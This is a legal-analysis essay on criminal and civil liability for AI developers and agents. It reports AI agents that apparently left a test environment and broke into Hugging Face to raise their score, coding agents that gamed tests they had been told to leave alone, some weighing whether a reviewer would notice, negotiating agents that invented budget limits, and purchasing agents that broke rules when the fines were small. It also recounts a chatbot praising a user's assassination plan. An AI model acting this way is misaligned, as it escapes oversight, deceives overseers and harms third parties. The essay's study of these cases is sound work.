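### Investigations and lawsuits after the Hugging Face intrusion

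President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, several weeks before the intrusions. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, including by using AI agents to obtain data for a criminal purpose. Cohen and colleagues warn that developers may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may make prosecution more likely, but it cannot create a crime or change the mental state that the CFAA requires. Voss reads the order as aimed at people who use AI agents to hack on purpose, which seems right.

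Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose models had carried it out. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. As of Voss's essay, Hugging Face had chosen not to sue, and OpenAI had accepted it into a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models. Weil pointed out that the usual practical obstacles to a lawsuit were absent, since OpenAI had identified itself, had publicly described its decision to weaken safeguards, and could afford to pay. A victim with a business relationship to protect may still prefer an apology, so private lawsuits will not always give developers a reason to be careful.

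In early August, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve the company's records of the incident (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records in AI agent hacking*). They also wanted any notes the AI agent had left for later versions of itself (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A company that destroys records after receiving such a letter can expect a court to hold that against it, though the letter itself is not an accusation. In early October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, revealed that he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* indicates that his was not the first.

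California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

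These claims avoid the main weakness of a CFAA prosecution, because Bonta does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face. What OpenAI knew will still matter. In a public nuisance case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its AI agents had left the test environment. If OpenAI's staff missed the signs, they may have been negligent, but if they saw them and let the tests continue, they knowingly took a risk.

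An injunction could also affect developers more than a fine would. It could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models before another intrusion happens, whereas the CFAA's penalties come after one. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, which would be a small amount for OpenAI unless the court counted a great many violations.

### Machine initiative or human decision

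Cohen and colleagues quote one expert who saw in the intrusions the highest level of autonomy yet in a language model's cyber operations. They also quote others who called the OpenAI incident "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had decided to reduce the safeguards.

Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face or planned the attack, and the models found a way to raise their score that their instructions did not allow. But people still chose the task, reduced the safeguards and decided how closely to watch the test, and a developer that tests models for hacking ability should expect them to show some initiative.

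Cohen and colleagues conclude that both descriptions support liability under the CFAA, but this seems hasty. If the machine started the intrusion without a human decision, there is no person to punish under the CFAA. If the intrusion resulted from a human decision, that decision was to run a dangerous test, which may have been reckless but was not an intentional intrusion.

For compensation, the human decision is the more useful fact, because a court hearing a negligence claim can ask directly whether OpenAI took reasonable care in running the test. A California law in force since January 2026 also stops defendants from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, although the claimant must still prove the rest of the claim. Weil would go further and make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable. He would also require them to carry insurance as soon as they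 start using a model internally, because OpenAI ran its test before any release of its most capable model.

Criminal law would need a new offence to cover OpenAI's decision, perhaps recklessly running an AI system that breaks into other people's computers. Ropes & Gray notes growing interest in legislation on access by AI agents. A recklessness offence would give developers a strong reason to check that a test is isolated before they start it. But it would also have to allow hacking tests, since a developer that stopped running them would know less about what its models could do after release.

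## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI: can a chatbot's words make its maker an accomplice?

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI intended a crime. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is investigating a charge that would be harder to prove. In April 2026 he opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was an accomplice to murder, because a man accused of a mass shooting had consulted its chatbot, ChatGPT, beforehand. A person carried out the shooting, and ChatGPT contributed only words.

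### The investigation

Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, then a student at Florida State University, of killing two people and wounding six others there on 17 April 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about weapons and about the time and place of an attack, according to the state's first review of his chats. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports that more than 200 AI messages are in evidence in his case. Uthmeier later added to the investigation the killing of two University of South Florida students, whose alleged attacker had also asked ChatGPT questions, according to WUFT (2026).

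Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". According to his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also subpoenaed organisation charts for three dates, a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the Florida State University shooting. Uthmeier said he would decide whether the company was criminally liable after seeing its policies and training materials, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

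OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She added that the company gave the police information about the suspect's account after the shooting.

The investigation was still under way in September 2026, and Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its staff by early December. The state has also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer-protection law, and a federal judge sent that case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty for Ikner. His trial will not start before June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*).

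### What makes someone an accomplice

In Florida, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it, provided someone commits or attempts the crime. Words can be enough, so a neighbour who tells a burglar which house is empty may be guilty of burglary if the burglar breaks in.

But Florida's standard jury instructions also require a conscious intent that the crime take place, so a neighbour who was only gossiping is innocent. Uthmeier's comparison omits this requirement. A librarian who answered the same questions without suspecting anything would not face a murder charge, but a friend who knew of the plan and kept answering might. In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, the criminal defence lawyer Sheppard (2026) thinks the gunman had made his intentions clear. OpenAI describes the answers as factual, but a factual answer can still help someone whose plans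 are obvious.

Knowing that a customer is a criminal is often not enough to make a supplier an accomplice. Sheppard relies on *People v. Lauria* (1967), in which a man who ran a telephone answering service knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. A California court held that he had not joined in their crimes, because he charged them the normal price and had no stake in their business. The case helps OpenAI less than Sheppard suggests, because it concerned a minor offence and the court left open whether knowledge alone might be enough for a serious one.

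Two federal prosecutions give a better idea of what intent looks like in a company. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, compares the website Backpage with the delivery company FedEx. Backpage's staff rewrote prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its filters. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept delivering for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

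OpenAI looks more like FedEx than Backpage, since it offers ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people, most of them with lawful purposes. But FedEx carried sealed parcels, while ChatGPT composes each answer for the person asking. That difference favours the prosecution, because detailed help of this kind is usually good evidence of intent, although at Backpage people rather than software wrote the advice.

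### The missing employee

A court normally finds a company's intent in one of its employees, as it did with Pomeroy and the New York Central railroad. Florida would therefore need to show that someone at OpenAI knew what Ikner was planning and wanted him to succeed. Nothing made public suggests that anyone there read his chats before the shooting. Even if an employee had read them and encouraged him, OpenAI might not be guilty, because the *New York Central* rule requires the employee to have meant, at least partly, to benefit the company, and a shooting does not benefit OpenAI.

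#### Treating the model's knowledge as OpenAI's

Prosecutors could argue that ChatGPT itself was the employee. Just Security's guide suggests that courts may extend *New York Central* to AI agents by asking whether the agent acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit. Under that approach, OpenAI would count as knowing whatever a user told ChatGPT.

Even then, the prosecutor would lack proof of intent. Sheppard argues that software has no desire for the user to succeed, however helpful it appears, and proposes changing the law to punish a "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind. A chatbot would meet this test if it had full information about a highly foreseeable crime and still gave answers that clearly helped. A jury could apply the test by reading the chat, but a court that adopted it without legislation would be rewriting the definition of an accomplice. Sheppard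 leaves open whom the state would punish.

Her test would give developers a strong reason to make their models stop answering once a user reveals a plan to hurt someone. But if a hint that the model missed did not count as knowledge, the test could also discourage developers from training models to recognise hints. Legislators could avoid this by asking what a reasonable person would have understood from the same messages.

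#### Adding up what the staff knew

In the Bank of New England case, the jury could combine what different employees knew. Suppose one OpenAI employee knew that some users were planning violence, and another knew that ChatGPT answered questions about guns. Together, they would know that somebody would probably misuse ChatGPT one day. Gun shops and map publishers know the same about their own products, but that doesn't make them accomplices to every shooting. A court also can't combine employees' intent the way it can combine their knowledge.

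*Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (2026), by the Jones Walker lawyers Ramsden and Loring, suggests another possibility, that OpenAI was wilfully blind. Courts usually apply this idea to someone who strongly suspects a particular fact and deliberately avoids confirming it, such as a courier who never looks inside a suspicious suitcase, so prosecutors would probably have to show that OpenAI suspected something about Ikner.

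OpenAI's systems did flag the account of another user, who allegedly went on to carry out an attack in British Columbia in February 2026 in which eight people died. Staff considered alerting the police, but the company decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Michigan Public cites. OpenAI had banned the user, who opened a second account. This is much closer to specific knowledge and could matter a great deal in a negligence claim. But OpenAI was hardly trying to help a user it had banned. The attack also came ten months after the Florida shooting, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI knew in April 2025.

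#### Recklessness in the design

The third approach is to accuse OpenAI of causing the deaths through its own recklessness, rather than of being an accomplice. The most natural charge in Florida would be manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires something close to a reckless disregard for human life. Uthmeier seems to have had this in mind when he said that his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". But failing to do what one should have done may be only ordinary negligence, which is not enough for this charge.

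Prosecutors have rarely convicted a manufacturer this way. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto, whose fuel tank Ford allegedly knew was dangerous, but the jury acquitted the company. Just Security's guide contrasts this with *People v. Knoller*, in which a California jury convicted a woman of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had taken the dogs out without muzzles despite repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents.

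OpenAI's position would be closer to Knoller's if its own tests had shown that ChatGPT often kept helping users who said they meant to kill, and a manager had released it even though a workable fix was available. *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (The Star, 2026) reports that Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that a conviction would be difficult in practice without internal documents acknowledging the risk. The published subpoena list includes policies and organisation charts but does not mention test results. It also covers a full year after the shooting, but a policy written in 2026 cannot prove that OpenAI ignored a risk in 2025.

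### R v Chail

An English case involved a chatbot that was much more encouraging. On Christmas Day 2021, the police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had come to kill the Queen. Chail had discussed the plan with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, recounts that when Chail told Sarai he was an assassin, the reply was "I'm impressed", and that Sarai later called his purpose "very wise". (Krook mistakenly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace.)

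Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, beginning in a psychiatric hospital. According to Krook, the judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Under English law, very little encouragement can be enough to make someone an accomplice. In *R v Gianetto* (1997), the Court of Appeal approved the example of a husband who answers "oh goody" when another man says he is going to kill the husband's wife. Krook concludes that a human who had written Sarai's messages would probably have been guilty too.

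Only Chail faced charges. The judge was sentencing a man who had admitted his crimes and had no need to consider whether Replika's maker was liable, so the case does not show that English law protects chatbot makers. But a prosecutor would have run into the same problem as Uthmeier, because an accessory in England must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and there is no sign that anyone at the company knew Chail existed. A companion app that praises whatever its user proposes may well be recklessly designed, but a manslaughter charge was not available either, because nobody was hurt at Windsor.

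### The penalties Uthmeier proposed

In September 2026, Uthmeier said he would ask Florida's legislators for "criminal sanctions for these companies when their chatbots break the law". *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that, under the plan, a company would be liable if it owned, controlled or distributed an AI product that participated in a crime. The state would target companies with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. A court could fine them heavily, order them to pay victims, appoint a monitor, or suspend their activity in Florida. Legislators cannot consider the plan before March 2027 without a special session.

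On this description, the prosecutor would no longer need a guilty employee, only proof that there was a crime, that the chatbot took part in it, and that the company controlled the chatbot. The chat log and the company's documents might prove most of this.

American law already has some crimes of this kind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had got into a warehouse. He had not intended this, but he had the authority to fix it. Courts accept such offences more readily when the penalties are small, and his fine was $250. Suspending OpenAI's business in a state of more than 20 million people would be a much larger penalty.

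The bill's wording could also bring back the problem of intent. If it punishes companies whose products "aid or abet" a crime, courts may give those words their usual meaning. The Supreme Court did so in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorists' use of social media, and required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation". Legislators who want to punish companies without proof of intent would have to say so in the law. They would also have to define "participated", so that a prosecutor couldn't charge the maker of a map app that gave a robber directions to the bank.

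A developer with hundreds of millions of users can't prevent every misuse. If reasonable precautions were no defence, it would have reason to make its chatbot refuse many lawful questions, including those of hunters and crime novelists. A defence like the one in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act would give it less reason to do so while keeping the incentive to take precautions. The monitor may be the most useful of the penalties because it could check that the company had fixed a known fault, whereas a fine mostly costs shareholders money. The payments would help victims less than they might expect, since the state would first have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

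The phrase "practical control" matters for deployers. A bank that puts ChatGPT in its own app arguably distributes it but has no say in how OpenAI trains it, so the bank would want the law to require practical control in every case.

### Free speech

The First Amendment protects a lot of information that criminals can use, including chemistry textbooks, but it protects much less when the speaker means to help with a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book.

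OpenAI has made no such concession. The free speech defence is therefore strongest where prosecutors cannot prove intent, which makes it a bigger threat to Uthmeier's proposed law than to a charge of aiding and abetting. The widow of one of the Florida victims is suing OpenAI and has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

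Ramsden and Loring add that courts are wary of forcing companies to monitor everyone's communications or suppress lawful but troubling speech. This worry applies mainly to a duty to report users to the police. A developer can train a model to decline certain requests without having employees read any chats, though the model will then refuse some people with good reasons to ask.

### Causation

An accomplice's help does not have to be decisive. A lookout is guilty even if no police car ever comes past. OpenAI could argue that Ikner chose to shoot, that he could have found the same facts with a search engine, and that he would probably have attacked anyway, but this is a weak defence to a charge of aiding and abetting.

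To convict OpenAI of manslaughter, Florida would not have to prove intent, but it would have to prove that the company's recklessness caused the deaths. That could fail, because courts often treat another person's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, although some make an exception where the crime was foreseeable. On an accomplice charge, causation would be fairly easy to prove but intent very hard. Uthmeier's proposal could spare prosecutors both difficulties if "participated" requires less than "caused".

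### Fair notice

People should be able to find out what is criminal before they do it. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so Florida could not use the proposed penalties to punish OpenAI for the 2025 shooting.

The complaint of surprise is weaker against existing accomplice law, which is much older than ChatGPT and covers advice of any kind. A company that wanted a murder to succeed could not say that the law surprised it. Matthew Galeotti, then head of the US Justice Department's criminal division, took a similar line in an August 2025 speech about digital assets, though his remarks do not bind Florida. He said that the law is "technology neutral", but also that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime".

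A manslaughter charge raises a more serious problem of notice, because in April 2025 no court had explained what precautions a chatbot maker must take. Prosecutors could reply that a company doesn't need a precedent to know that it must not ignore a deadly risk it is aware of. But Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told AFP that regulation would be "a much more sensible system" than prosecution. With regulation, developers would at least know the required precautions in advance.

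## Proposals to put duties or punishment on the AI itself

Florida's attorney general said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. He is investigating OpenAI instead. Some legal scholars have asked whether a court could convict an AI system. Others would give AI agents legal duties but reserve any punishment for the humans behind them. The closest thing to an arrest of an AI system so far was probably in January 2015, when Swiss prosecutors seized an art project whose shopping program had bought ecstasy.

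### The Random Darknet Shopper

The artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo wrote the program, called the Random Darknet Shopper, in autumn 2014. It spent the artists' bitcoin on random items from Agora, an illegal online market, and had them sent to a Swiss gallery, which displayed them. Besides the pills, it bought counterfeit trainers, according to Time's *A Drug-Buying Robot Has Been Freed From Police Custody*, and a scan of a Hungarian passport, according to Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015).

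Prosecutors in St. Gallen seized the whole artwork the day after the exhibition closed, to destroy the drugs before they harmed anyone. Vice reports that the prosecutors later charged nobody because they considered possessing the ecstasy a reasonable way to start a public debate, which mattered more than the small risk. Smoljo and Weisskopf had accepted responsibility for whatever the program did. According to Dazed's *Police release MDMA buying online art bot without charge*, they announced that both they and the program were "cleared of all charges", although prosecutors had not filed any.

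It's hard to say what punishing the program could have meant. A fine would have come out of the artists' bitcoin. If the police had deleted the program, the artists could have installed another copy. The prosecutors did roughly the equivalent of locking it up for three months, but it would have shopped the same way afterwards, because it chose at random and could not learn to avoid drugs unless its makers rewrote it. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, cites the purchases as an example of crime "by" AI, as opposed to crime with AI or against it, but random selection gave the program no real control over what it bought.

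### Hallevy's three models

In 2010, the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy set out three ways in which criminal law could deal with an offence that an AI system carries out:

- The AI as innocent agent. Someone programs a factory robot to burn the factory down at night. The robot starts the fire, and the court convicts the programmer of arson.
- The AI as the source of a foreseeable crime. A pilot decides to turn back because of a storm, and the autopilot, whose program tells it to complete the mission, kills the pilot as an obstacle. Nobody wanted this, but the programmer or user may still be guilty if a reasonable person would have foreseen it.
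- The AI as offender. The system carries out the forbidden act with the required mental state, so the court convicts it, along with any guilty humans.

Only convicting the AI itself would be new to criminal law. The foreseeable-crime model works like negligence, so it normally cannot support a conviction for an offence that requires intent, such as computer intrusion under the CFAA. Hallevy makes an exception for people who were already planning a crime. If two people use an AI system to rob a bank and it kills a guard, they could be guilty of the killing as well as the robbery.

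The foreseeable-crime model would have posed the greatest legal risk to the Swiss artists. Hallevy defines knowledge as taking in facts and understanding them, and intent as having an aim and acting to achieve it. Even by these definitions, the Shopper program could not have been an offender, because it did not know what it was buying. A modern AI agent might have that knowledge. Suppose a user asks an agent for a cheap sedative, and the agent writes in its log that the law requires a prescription, then orders the pills from a seller who doesn't ask for one. On Hallevy's view, the agent could be guilty of an offence.

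Hallevy argues that criminal liability requires only the act and the mental state, so an offender doesn't need any moral understanding. He also suggests that AI systems could have defences, with a malfunction treated like insanity and a computer virus like intoxication. However, the act and the mental state aren't always enough for a conviction. A seven-year-old can know that a toy belongs to a shop and take it on purpose, but in most countries courts can't convict her, because she can't yet properly understand why stealing is wrong. Nobody has shown that an AI system can understand this.

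### Could an AI agent have mens rea?

Gervais and Nay think the law can avoid much of this problem. Courts can't look into human minds either, so they infer intent from conduct, especially from how someone responds to obstacles. Gervais and Nay designed their web-server and negotiation experiments to test whether AI agents show similar signs of intent.

The agent kept the same goal in all fifty web-server trials. It finished most often in the hardest trials, where all four kinds of failure occurred at once. Small repairs could not work in those trials, so it started over, for instance in another programming language. In the negotiations, one agent had to keep the price down and get the source code, while the other had to maximise revenue and protect the company's intellectual property. Every negotiation ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the rounds allowed.

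These results need some caution because the article doesn't give the completion rates, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human steering. The experiments also didn't compare the agents with simpler software, which matters because even a thermostat keeps the same goal, and nobody infers intent from that. More importantly, building a web server is lawful, so an agent that persists with it shows purpose but not guilty intent. The negotiating agents came closer to showing guilty intent when they invented budget limits, because these were false statements that helped them. However, human negotiators often do the same, and it is seldom a crime.

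Ozer and Nti (2026) offer better evidence in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They gave coding agents small tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but their work would be accepted only if every test passed, so an honest agent had to fail. Two Claude models never cheated. Five other models cheated in 467 of 600 attempts, mostly by fitting their code to the faulty test. In 97% of those cases, the agent noted the conflict in its written reasoning, and in 34% it called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

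Notes like these would be good evidence of knowledge in a case against a human employee. But the agents had broken a programming instruction rather than a criminal law, and the judges that read their reasoning were AI models, including one that had cheated in the experiment.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes keeping a model's internal workings out of civil trials because researchers cannot yet interpret them reliably enough. A court would instead use the agent's log to compare what the user authorised with what the agent did. This comparison may be enough to show that the agent exceeded its instructions, but mens rea (a guilty mind) also depends on what the agent knew at the time. The agent's written reasoning can help establish this, although it may not match the computation that produced the act. If courts treat that reasoning as evidence of mens rea, developers will have a reason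 to record less of it.

In a 2024 essay, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the premise that AI programs have no intentions but still "create risks of harm to people". The law can either ascribe an intention to such a program or hold someone to a standard of reasonable behaviour. They mostly prefer the reasonableness standard, which they apply to the people and companies that make and use AI. They don't want anyone to get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with a program.

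In the United States, for example, a politician who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a newspaper replaced its reporters with a chatbot that invented a bribery story, the newspaper could argue that the chatbot knew nothing and that no human had read the story before publication. Under a reasonableness standard, the court would ask whether the newspaper had taken sensible precautions, such as having an editor check any accusation of a crime.

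For compensation, this seems simpler than deciding what a program intended. It helps less when a statute punishes only intentional conduct, because a company that was merely careless has not committed the offence. Gervais and Nay face the same difficulty, because they also reject the idea of a guilty machine.

### Desert and incapacitation

Even if an AI agent could have mens rea, a court would need a reason to punish it, and one traditional reason is that offenders deserve it. In a 2019 article on punishing AI, the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch focused on crimes for which no human is to blame. They argue that desert is less of an obstacle than it seems, because courts already punish companies, which have no feelings. A program might also be culpable in a thin sense if it gave too little weight to people's interests when choosing what to do.

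Gervais and Nay disagree, because they think punishment makes sense only for someone whom others can meaningfully blame. Krook compares AI agents to psychopaths, who may promise to reform but feel no guilt. The comparison doesn't fully support his conclusion, since courts regularly send psychopaths to prison. However, psychopaths dislike being in prison, and it is far from clear that an AI agent can dislike anything. The company example has a similar weakness, because shareholders lose money when a company is fined, even if the company itself feels nothing. If AI systems could suffer, it would make more sense to say they deserve punishment, and also to give them a lawyer and a fair trial.

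Punishment can also stop an offender from doing more harm. Hallevy adapts the usual sentences for this purpose by replacing the death penalty with deletion, prison with a period out of service, and a fine with community work if the AI system has no money to pay it.

Krook objects that it is unclear what a court should switch off. If it switches off a single chat session, the user can open another, but switching off the whole model also shuts down copies that did nothing wrong. An agent that has copied itself elsewhere may escape punishment altogether.

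A regulator could often deal with a dangerous model better without a trial. The developer can retrain the model and update every copy on its servers. The regulator could order this as it would a recall of faulty brakes, without having to prove that the model had a guilty mind. The order wouldn't reach copies that people run on their own computers, but convicting the model wouldn't reach them either.

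### Would AI agents respond to threats?

Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor (2024) also doubt that anyone can meaningfully blame an AI system, but they think the law could deter one. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They propose a system of sanctions separate from criminal law, aimed at what they call *machina economica*, a machine that counts a penalty against an action when deciding whether to take it.

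Suppose the manipulation would earn $1 million and the regulator catches one manipulator in ten. An agent that maximizes expected profit should avoid it if the penalty is more than $10 million.

A penalty works only if the agent counts it as its own loss, and the agent will do so only if somebody has built it that way. A developer who can make an agent dislike penalties for manipulation can presumably also train it not to manipulate. A general aversion to penalties might still be useful for offences the developer hadn't thought of, but it could also make the agent try to avoid getting caught. In 35% of the cheating cases Ozer and Nti studied, the agent considered in its reasoning whether a reviewer would notice.

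Language-model agents don't usually maximise a fixed profit figure, so only experiments can show whether threats work on them. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants instructed to save money. An environmental rule required the company to use certified suppliers, but the cheapest of these charged $5,200, while an uncertified supplier charged $2,800.

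When the instructions stated the rule without a penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed only 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it always obeyed again. Gemini seems to have treated the small fine as the price of breaking the rule, as people sometimes do. Other models, including GPT-OSS-120B, obeyed every time even with the small fine. But the company would have paid these fines, so Gemini was protecting the company's money rather than itself.

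Ozer and Nti tested the effect of telling models that a human auditor would review every change. This notice cut cheating by Kimi K3 from 57 of 60 attempts to 26, and by GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75%. It barely changed the results for DeepSeek and Qwen, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time with or without it. In the planned analysis of five models, which did not include Kimi or Gemini, the overall effect was too uncertain to count as a finding. The notice threatened no penalty, so the experiment tested only whether the prospect of discovery reduces cheating.

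Experiments with simulated societies also give mixed results. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players pay into a common fund and can then punish one another. The chance to punish helps people cooperate, but it did not help the language-model agents at any model size tested. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where the punished agent offended again after 49 of 57 sanctions, although 54 of those sanctions fell on one agent whose instructions told it to seek conflict. By contrast, *Law in Silico* (2025) found that simulated crime fell as the expected punishment rose. But the model was playing citizens of various countries, so the result may only reflect what it had learned about how deterrence works on people.

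A clear instruction worked better than any of these threats. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over a faulty test and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

### Condemnation and the wish to punish

A conviction also condemns what the offender did, and a victim may want that even if it changes nothing else. Abbott and Sarch count this among the possible benefits of punishing AI.

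Many people seem to want AI agents themselves to be punished. In two studies with 3,559 participants, Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) found that people wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm, even though they did not think the agents had mental states. They also doubted that punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved, and were unwilling to let the agents own assets, which an agent would need to pay a fine.

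People who want to condemn a machine could be too lenient with the humans responsible. Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart (2021) asked 347 people about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system seemed, the more readily participants called it reckless, and the results suggested that they shifted some of the blame away from the person using it. A company might therefore welcome a trial of its software, particularly if it has a newer version ready to sell and would lose little if the old one were punished.

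Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is coherent but that its drawbacks probably outweigh its benefits. One of their worries is that a conviction would treat AI systems as persons and strengthen the case for giving them rights. They prefer modest changes to the law on humans, such as paying victims from insurance and naming a responsible person for each AI system, much as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act does for self-driving cars.

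### Law-Following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should have legal duties without necessarily having rights. They would call an AI agent a "legal actor", meaning that the law would treat it as able to act and to break a legal duty. It would not have to be a legal person, although Utah's ban on AI personhood might forbid even legal actor status.

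Their main argument is that AI agents can read laws, reason about them and change what they do accordingly. We normally blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

The proposal mainly targets what O'Keefe and colleagues call AI henchmen. A henchman is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for the user, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Gemini's purchases under the small fine closely resembled this behavior. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about henchmen in government, where a henchman could carry out unlawful orders that a human official might refuse, and where legal immunities often prevent victims from suing.

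#### How this differs from a comparison with a human

Other proposals would make developers pay if their AI does something that would be a crime or a civil wrong for a human. Suppose an official tells an AI agent in a benefits office to delete the records of people who criticised the mayor. Under such a law, a court would later ask whether a human clerk who did this would have been guilty and, if so, who should pay. Under Law-Following AI, the agent itself would have a duty to refuse. An office that used an agent willing to obey such orders could be breaking the law even if nobody ever gave the agent such an order.

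Offences that require a mental state again involve comparing the AI agent with a human. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to handle these offences. One is to infer what the agent knew from the information people had given it. Another is to ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. A third is to write a separate criminal code for AI agents that leaves out mental states. Under that code's fraud law, an agent that made a false statement to get someone's money would be guilty whether or not it understood that the statement was false.

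#### Who would enforce it

Humans would bear the consequences of a breach. O'Keefe and colleagues would use damages and fines to discourage people from developing or using henchmen. Anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes setting such as government would first have to show that it follows the law. Technical measures could also keep henchmen off large computing systems. Krook adds that a deployer could be strictly liable for an agent that isn't law-following, but says this might need further legislation.

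This gives developers a more specific incentive than ordinary liability does, because an agent that fails the test can't enter that market. A regulator should test an agent by giving it work to do and seeing whether it breaks the law, since asking it about the law may reveal very little. GPT-5.6 did not choose a shortcut in any of the 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, but it cheated in 86% of their coding tasks.

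#### Objections

Critics fear that duties for AI agents would distract from the duties of the people behind them. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that those people would have an additional duty to make sure their agents follow the law. This answer is sound in principle, but a legislature would have to write both duties into the statute. If it imposed only the agent's duty, a company could argue that it had supplied a well-designed agent and that the agent alone was at fault.

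Another problem is deciding which laws the agent must follow. Nobody obeys every law perfectly, and an agent that tried to might refuse to help with anything legally uncertain. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore concentrate on the core of criminal law, constitutional law and the basic rules on civil wrongs, and allow agents to take some legal risks. Their argument also relies on the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws, so it doesn't extend to dictatorships, where a law-following agent might have a legal duty to report dissidents.

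It is also uncertain how well developers can build such agents. In Okamoto and colleagues' tests of purchasing assistants, an employee's plea of an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less when the rule was stated neutrally and the fine was small. When the researchers told the assistants to obey all applicable laws whatever the user asked, Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100%, but none of the other eleven models got above 45%.

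This is strong evidence against relying on a sentence in the prompt. It is weaker evidence against the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, who want developers to build respect for the law into the agent. Two Claude models never cheated in Ozer and Nti's 240 coding attempts, which suggests that training can make models follow rules fairly dependably, at least in simple tasks.

### Giving AI systems private-law rights

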